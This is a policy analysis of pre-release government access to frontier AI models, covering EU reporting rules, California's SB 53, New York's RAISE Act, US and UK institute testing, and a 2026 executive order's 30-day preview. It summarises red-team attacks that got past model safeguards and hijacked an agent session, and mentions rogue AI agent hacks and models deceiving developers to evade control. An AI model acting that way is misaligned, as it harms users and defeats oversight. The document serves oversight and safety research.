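The Commission had known about the incidents for months through informal contact, which was much faster than the legal process. Officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office may also lack the people to use what it receives. In a 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They described its employees as exceptional, but few and constantly facing urgent deadlines. If developers release 30 frontier models a year, a new Model Report would arrive about every 12 days. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the most demanding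 duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them. According to etailment, the Commission is preparing its own secure test environments.

### California's SB 53

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

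Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified old one, the developer has to publish a transparency report on its website. The report lists basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer also has to summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
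- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework, which it must also publish

A system card meets the requirement if it contains all this. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

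An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the state's law a "very light-touch approach". The law doesn't prescribe any tests, and developers can publish a summary where the EU would require full results. State officials see the report at the same time as everyone else and cannot block the release. However, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

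In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's framework required at that rating. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The group could check whether OpenAI had followed its framework because OpenAI had published its assessment, but customers already had the model by then.

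The law's definition of "deploy" excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a developer can send the model to outside testers without publishing a report. But the developer normally has to publish one when it gives the model to its first customers. If this limited release comes several weeks before the general one, governments everywhere can read the report in between.

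Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

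Of SB 53's requirements, the one on internal use could inform a government earliest. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Three months is long compared with the time a new model spends in internal use. If a company uses a model internally for 30 days before release and sends a summary every 91 days, the chance that a summary falls within those 30 days is 30/91, or about one in three, assuming the company doesn't time the summaries and the release around each other.

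It is also unclear who could act on a warning. The office has to keep these summaries confidential and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law explicitly allows the office to pass incident reports to the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries. State emergency planners might therefore learn about a dangerous model that CAISI doesn't know about.

### New York's RAISE Act

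New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. The final version drops the ban, closely follows California's SB 53, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

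New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a transparency report. They will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
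| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report due | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release | By release |
| Main recipient | AI Office | The public | The public |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
| Power to restrict or recall a model | Yes | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A yearly audit might improve all of a company's reports, but it won't provide information about a particular model before release.

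### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Before these laws, developers could release a model first and report on it later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025, and published a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter, 22 days later, on April 16. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

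During those three weeks, paying subscribers could use the model, but outsiders had little to judge it by except Google's benchmark scores. When the model card came out, it was short and did not mention Google's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities. Google later disclosed information that network defenders could have used in March. The model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyber capability, which meant that a version from the next few months might give attackers serious help.

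The EU's Code would have given Google until April 15 to send the full report, which was fifteen business days from March 25 and one day before Google published the card. But Google would have needed the AI Office's trust, and would have had to send its reasons for the release immediately. In California, Google might have argued that an experimental release was mainly a way of evaluating the model, but that would be hard to argue for a product it offered to paying subscribers.

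Voluntary reporting remained patchy after this episode. Ziosi and colleagues still described the adoption of model and system cards as uneven in 2026.

### Is release day early enough?

Reports due at launch cause very little delay, because the leading developers already write system cards and no model has to wait for a reviewer. The EU's expectations for outside testing could add more delay. A developer that would otherwise give outside testers one week might have to delay the release by three more weeks, unless the testers start on a late checkpoint.

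A report on release day comes too late for a government to ask for a fix or a delay, or to give defenders a head start. The AI Office can still restrict a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but a recall would achieve little if the developer has let people download the weights.

Action after release has also been slow so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together made four main releases between August 2 and early December 2026. By the end of that period, the Commission was still preparing its first formal proceedings against the two companies, over incidents it had known about since July.

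Supporters of launch-day reports can reply that a known deadline makes developers do the work earlier. A company can't explain why a model's risks are acceptable until it has assessed them. If outside evaluators need four weeks and the company needs another week to write up the results, testing has to start about five weeks before release. The Code also requires a full risk assessment before release, even if the AI Office agrees to wait for the full report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might shape what is expected of developers worldwide.

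This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In February 2026, when the EU's rules already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, UK AISI and CAISI had no more than a week each with Claude Opus 4.6. That doesn't prove a breach, because 20 business days is only an example and the Code doesn't require every tester to get the same time. The time outsiders had with models released since August 2026 would be a better test, but little about it is public. Competition also gives companies a reason to test less. *KI-Angriffe* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under pressure will release products they have not tested enough.

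Even if deadlines make developers start earlier, only the developers learn the results earlier. The government gets a better report, but still on release day. Several bills in Congress would require review before release. A smaller change would be to make the EU's interim report due two weeks before release. The company already has to write down its reasons for releasing the model, so this would delay a release only if the company made its decision in the last two weeks. It could send a correction if late tests changed the findings. The AI Office would then have ten business days to ask questions or warn defenders, if it had staff available to read the report.

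## Voluntary testing by the US and UK government institutes

The US and UK governments already get some information before release through voluntary agreements with developers. The US AI Safety Institute signed the first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. The institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

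The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did most of its known work as CAISI.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not on the list.

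### What the agreements provide

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the arrangements of May 2026:

- CAISI can test models before release and go on testing them afterwards.
- Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments, which presumably lets evaluators use secret knowledge about weapons or about weak points in government systems.
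- Experts from other agencies can join in and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.
- CAISI and the developers share information, and the developers can then improve their products if they choose to.

The announcements of 2024 and 2026 mention no minimum period of access, no deadline for results, and no duty for a developer to wait for the results before releasing the model.

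By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. If it did all of them under the agreements, that is about one every two weeks since August 2024. The announcement doesn't break the total down by developer or separate tests before release from tests after it. The total also doesn't show how long before launch CAISI delivered its results, or how often a developer changed or postponed anything because of them.

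### What the 2025 tests found

More detail is available about the two institutes' 2025 work because both companies described it on September 12, 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, though it didn't state for how long. CAISI used that time to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. Its testers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and this worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the agent's computer session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

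If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported a false negative. The early access also seems to have helped only after launch, when customers were already using the product. Fixing the problem in one day was much better than leaving customers exposed for a long time, but it did not provide a warning before release.

UK AISI started earlier and worked on a different problem. In May 2025 it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. This was about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out in July and three months before GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the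 safeguards, and UK AISI would attack again.

UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, and retraining its filters. By the end, UK AISI could still find general ways around the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

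Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar year of work. Both institutes tested several versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after those models came out. Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on known weaknesses, and the scores its filters gave to each message. The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the filters. One of these led Anthropic to redesign the system, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic did not say how long repairs took, but said it kept daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

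Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to describe the work favourably, but the governments confirmed the outline. NIST (2025) said CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* said both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed. Neither company mentioned delaying a release because of a government's findings.

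The institutes' first joint test before a release, in 2024, was much more limited. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that they had access for a limited period before the model's release on October 22. They mostly compared its abilities with those of earlier models. It solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best older model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The institutes also found that known tricks usually got past the safeguards they tested. They gave Anthropic the findings before the release and published them four weeks after it. They called the findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have broadened them.

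In 2024, the institutes told Anthropic that its safeguards were weak, and in 2025 they kept working with the company long enough to test its fixes. That probably explains much of the difference in results. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that ongoing work finds more than a single evaluation.

Safeguards suit continuous study because a company can use the same filters on several models and change them without retraining the models. Dangerous capabilities are harder to study continuously, since each new model may have different ones. UK AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month that the companies praised long collaborations.

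### How standing agreements save time

A standing agreement lets the institute and the developer finish most of the preparation before a model arrives. By then, their lawyers have settled who may see what, the evaluators have security clearances, engineers have built a secure connection, and the tests are ready to run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has made no preparations when it hears of a new model. It needs 30 days to negotiate terms, then 10 to arrange secure access and 14 to build tests, so testing would begin on day 55. A developer that releases a model every 60 days would by then have the next one nearly ready. If the government had prepared in advance, it could begin testing within a day or two and test just as thoroughly.

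In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI showed how quickly they can assess a model when the tests are already prepared. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. The institutes already had a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and they had results for other models on it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

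The assessment came too late for the model's first release but four days before the planned release of its weights, which can't be taken back once they are public. It was also narrower than usual. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

Preparation doesn't guarantee early access, however. UK AISI still didn't get it for Claude Mythos 5.1, where there was a request for US testing to come first.

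### Ball and Frazier's case for a voluntary window

On the day CAISI announced the new agreements, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed adding a short, fixed testing period in *Kicking the Tires*. They were responding to reports that the administration wanted first access to new models with strong cyber capabilities. Dean W. Ball works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas.

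Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could make such access compulsory under existing law. They argue that no power in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden relied on in 2023 to require AI testing, neatly covers making a company hand over a model for vetting. The Act allows the president to put defence contracts ahead of other orders and to support the production of critical goods. It also allows the government to collect information from companies, usually to find weak points in supply chains. Courts would probably reject the stretched readings of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act that would be needed to compel access.

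They call this a preliminary review, and it leaves out at least one power, export controls. That summer the government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. So the government may be able to restrict a particular model even if the president cannot order a general system of review.

Ball and Frazier think a voluntary system could do most of what the administration wants. Developers would give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks. CISA's director could then use an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies find their weak points and watch for attacks.

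The link to CISA is the most useful part of the plan because it would bring the results to an agency that can help defenders. But if CAISI needs a week to test the model, defenders have only one or two weeks left, and deciding whether to release the money will take up some of that time. The law also requires that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently." Ball and Frazier think that releasing a powerful hacking model to everyone would probably count as a significant incident. It is less clear that a general ability to hack amounts to a *specific* incident, especially if the developer's safeguards might hold.

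Ball and Frazier argue that developers would agree to wait because they want to avoid both blame and stricter rules. They imagine a company releasing a model with strong cyber capabilities a few days before an election. If anyone then disputed the result, people could blame the model, and the company would have to explain why it had skipped federal testing. In return for companies' cooperation, CISA would have to protect the information they shared as carefully as it protects reports of software flaws.

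This argument is good for companies that expect a clean result or a quick fix. It is weaker for a company that expects bad news or whose rival is about to launch, and a government may most need the information in those cases. A company would accept the wait more readily if its main competitors also waited, or if CAISI could start testing on a late checkpoint.

### CAISI's capacity and independence

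Ball and Frazier's plan would rely more on CAISI, a small institute. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

Transformer also found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's contribution, since companies could not publish findings from classified tests. CAISI is also reputed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. But it has so few people that it would have trouble testing several models at once, and it has not received the money for a large expansion. One bill in Congress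 would raise its funding to only $20 million.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director in April 2026, reportedly because of his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

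Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, in which case test results would reach powerful officials sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to trust reassuring ones.

So far, access to officials seems to have mattered more than test results. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government's restrictions took it offline, but that its findings had little influence on what happened. No developer or federal official is legally required to listen to the institute. A developer can fix what CAISI finds, as OpenAI did within a day in 2025, or release the model anyway.

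### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

In June 2026, people familiar with the matter said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out that month's executive order on AI. They said CAISI went on testing models internally. Both claims appear in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) separately reported, from one unnamed source, that CAISI had been made to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

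The White House responded with general statements that neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Members of both parties have treated the instruction as real, or at least accepted that publication had stopped. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd's office issued a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), announcing the Republican's letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to explain why CAISI could no longer publish its reports.

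The halt was only partial. NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment in July, about six weeks after the reported instruction, and updated it in August. The assessment covered only cyber capabilities. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president's AI Action Plan had called for it to study them. In October, Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But a partner's test questions do not replace the institute's own assessments of models, and in November the Associated Press still reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

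Officials therefore probably did tell CAISI to stop, and allowed at least one exception, for a Chinese model. The evidence for the order comes from unnamed people, though the lack of reports is public. More documents might settle the matter, but the administration has been reluctant to provide them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key papers on its wider testing plans from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

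The halt probably has little effect on federal officials, who can still read CAISI's results. It affects state governments, hospitals and banks more, but even before June they could not rely on CAISI for early warning. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, was based on tests it ran after the model's release. They can get an official view of the strongest American models from UK AISI, which has published its finding that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out the 32-step network attack with some reliability.

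## The 30-day government preview in the June 2026 US executive order

CAISI's voluntary agreements don't set a fixed period for it to have a model before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers the government up to 30 days with a model that is unusually good at hacking. The order also gives a larger role to agencies that defend computer networks, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

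### How section 3 works

The preview is in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
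3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

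Officials presumably need some access to a model to decide whether it is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that decision. If the benchmark takes ten days and the full 30-day preview starts afterwards, the government has the model for 40 days. The order also doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree about a partner, or what happens if officials are still testing on day 30.

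Under its last clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, so officials can't use it to block a release. They keep whatever powers other laws give them, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it over a late review.

Section 2 gives officials a way to use what they learn. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute patches with the help of AI companies and infrastructure operators. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 financial-year funding for the clearinghouse.

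### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the 30 days end at the model's release to other trusted partners, which can come weeks before general release. The Congressional Research Service reads it this way and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Many reports instead described the 30 days as ending at general release. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* used the same end point.

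Suppose a developer gives trusted partners a model three weeks before general release, and the government uses its full 30 days:

| Days before general release | As the order is worded | As many reports described it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | Government access begins | |
| 30 | Government is still testing | Government access begins |
| 21 | Trusted partners get the model | Trusted partners get the model |
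| 0 | General release | General release |

In the order's version, officials have 30 days before any partner gets the model, compared with nine in the other version. The order's version can also delay general release. If the developer hands over a finished model and waits out each period, release comes 51 days after the handover instead of 30.

The difference matters most for models that are never generally released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models at hacking, only to selected organisations. If the 30 days ended at general release, they would never have started for this model.

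It is less clear whether an outside tester counts as a trusted partner. If UK AISI counts as one, a developer that offers the US government the full 30 days cannot share the model with UK AISI during that time. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that people were already asking in May whether allied governments count as trusted partners.

### Why 30 days and not 90 or 14

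Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Politico obtained that draft, and PPC Land (2026) quotes its main provisions. The draft allowed a preview of up to 90 days. Like the signed order, it counted the period back from the release to other trusted partners and ruled out mandatory licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the only notable changes in the signed order were the shorter period and a formal role for the commerce secretary.

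National security officials had wanted a 90-day preview, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that this was to give the Pentagon time to examine the models, secure its own systems, and warn other organisations about flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary vetting in the 90-day draft, Fortune (2026) reported.

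Gold and Holmes reported for CNN, in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, that some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The main argument for a shorter period was speed. WIRED reports that companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought 90 days was too burdensome in such a fast-moving industry. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that got in the way of America's lead over China.

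According to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, Sacks also worried that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. Other accounts say that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade Trump, but Musk and Meta said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

The signed order's 30 days fall between the two proposals. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying new models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) summarises the post). But a shorter period does not address the fear of a mandatory system, and BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that fear remained.

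The objection to 90 days was strong, because a 90-day preview of a finished model would have been longer than any gap between consecutive main releases by either Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026. A 30-day preview takes up 36% to 61% of a gap, and a 14-day preview takes up 17% to 29%.

Thirty days is fairly generous for testing alone. It contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU code's example of 20. But supporters of 90 days also wanted time to repair government systems. Under the signed order, many of those repairs have to wait for the period when trusted partners have the model, and the order doesn't set a minimum length for that period.

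### What is known of the August framework

The agencies finished the detailed rules, which the order calls a voluntary framework, by the August 1 deadline, a White House official confirmed to Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the finished rules with a small group of companies, which agreed to them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

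The administration has not published the framework. What follows comes from press reports, mostly Axios' *Scoop*, which rely on unnamed people:

- The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. They must also be state of the art and pose national security risks.
- Officials from several parts of the administration review each model.
- The government stores the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
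- Employees have limited access to the model during the 30 days.
- Developers should submit models as close to public release as possible.

Nolan's source said that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether the rules apply to it.

Leaving out open models creates a large gap, because their release cannot be undone. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open models would probably not have volunteered anyway, but an American developer might have. Some smaller companies may welcome the exemption because it spares them a review. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

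The limit on employees may apply to government staff who handle the submitted copy, which would fit with the rules on storage and logs. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. A limit on the developer's staff would reduce the risks of internal use, but it would also prevent developers from gathering the evidence that internal use provides, and engineers might find it harder to fix flaws that the reviewers report.

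### Launch-ready models and time for repairs

Testing a launch-ready model gives officials results that apply more closely to the version customers will use, but it leaves the developer less time to act on them.

In a hypothetical schedule, a developer finishes a model on day 20 and plans to give it to trusted partners on day 30. Reviewers need 15 days for their tests.

| The developer hands over | Reviewers finish | Time left for repairs | Release to partners |
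| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A checkpoint on day 0 | Day 15 | 15 days | Day 30 |
| The finished model on day 20, keeping the release date | Not before release | None | Day 30 |
| The finished model on day 20, with a full 30-day preview | Day 35 | 15 days | Day 50 |

In the first case, the model keeps changing for five days after the reviewers finish. In the third, the reviewers test the right version, but the partners get it 20 days late. Sacks claims that a 30-day preview need not delay releases. This is true only if the preview overlaps with work the developer still has to do, and the preference for launch-ready models reduces that overlap.

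Flaws that require retraining the model take longer to fix, and retraining produces a version that the reviewers have not tested.

An early checkpoint would often be good enough for the order's main purpose. Officials deciding whether to start patching government networks need only a rough idea of how well the model can hack. They need the final version mainly to judge its safeguards. A developer could submit a checkpoint on day 0 and the finished model on day 20, and reviewers could spend the last ten days on the safeguards and anything that had changed since the checkpoint.

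### The dispute over secrecy

The administration has said little about why it is keeping the framework private. The order requires a classified benchmark, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. A White House official told Axios that even if material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official added that talks with industry about next steps were continuing.

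A columnist at Semafor offered a fuller defence, arguing that nobody can yet certify that an AI model is safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new models. The columnist thought this head start could help with both cyberattack and defence, and was worth keeping private, but conceded that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

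Groups with different politics criticised the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stricter rules, called it a rulebook for protecting the public and said it can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reported. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or who the trusted partners were. Semafor pointed out that companies that officials did not brief have to decide whether to take part without having seen the rules.

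There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on known questions, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the United States most. But officials could publish the basic procedure without helping an attacker, including when the 30 days start, whether they can extend the period and which agencies receive the results. Without this information, a hospital or a state government can't tell whether anyone has reviewed a new model, and Congress can't easily tell whether reviews are causing delays.

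Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the process is. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary in name only, because the government had already restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This argument is convincing, at least for the largest developers, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's product offline is unlikely to refuse a request. This pressure probably lets the government see more models. But the think tank also warns that a president could quietly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, and companies have no published criteria to appeal to if they think a decision is unfair.

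The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it.

### US testing before British testing

One of those unknowns is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got access. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

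The American official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model", but it did not always exclude UK AISI. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, perhaps after US agencies had finished their own testing. It did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* suggested that UK AISI would not get access to these models either, though neither company confirmed this.

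Testing in sequence has some advantages. Fewer people have the model in the first weeks, which lowers the risk of a leak, and American defenders get a head start. If the US agencies share their findings, British testers can also start with the questions that remain.

The main drawback of testing in sequence is the added time. Suppose that US agencies need 30 days and UK AISI needs ten. Testing in sequence takes 40 days, while testing in parallel takes 30. If US agencies test first and the developer still releases the model on day 30, UK AISI gets no time to test it before release.

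Losing the second tester could matter a lot. If each institute independently has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, going from two testers to one raises the chance that the flaw is missed from 9% to 30%. The actual benefit of a second tester is smaller, because the institutes share some methods and would tend to miss the same things. Still, UK AISI is an odd tester to leave out, because it is much larger than the other institute.

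A staggered start would keep most of the advantages of both. UK AISI could test from day 20 to day 30, which would give US agencies nearly three weeks alone with the model and add no delay. British testers would have little time to follow up surprising results, but ten days is longer than they had with Opus 4.6.

The administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of October 11 that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the change the next day. When he was asked whether the change would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

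### Reviews since August

Neither the government nor the developers appear to have published which models went through the preview or how long each review took. The American official's remark about every new frontier model suggests that US agencies have tested several, but it doesn't show that any of them were previewed for the full 30 days.

Release dates limit how long the government previews could have been. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 28 days after the meeting where officials took companies through the framework, so a full 30-day preview would have had to start before that meeting. GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers exactly 30 days after the meeting, which left just enough time for a full preview. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, but gives no length for any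 government review. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI planned to open it to paying customers "in the coming days". Even if the government had a month with Astra, most of the first organisations had only a short head start over paying customers, although OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

The preview has not visibly slowed releases. The gap between Anthropic's main releases shrank in the autumn, from 84 days to 69. This fits Sacks's prediction that developers could comply without delay. The same pattern could also appear if reviews took much less than 30 days, or if some models were never reviewed.

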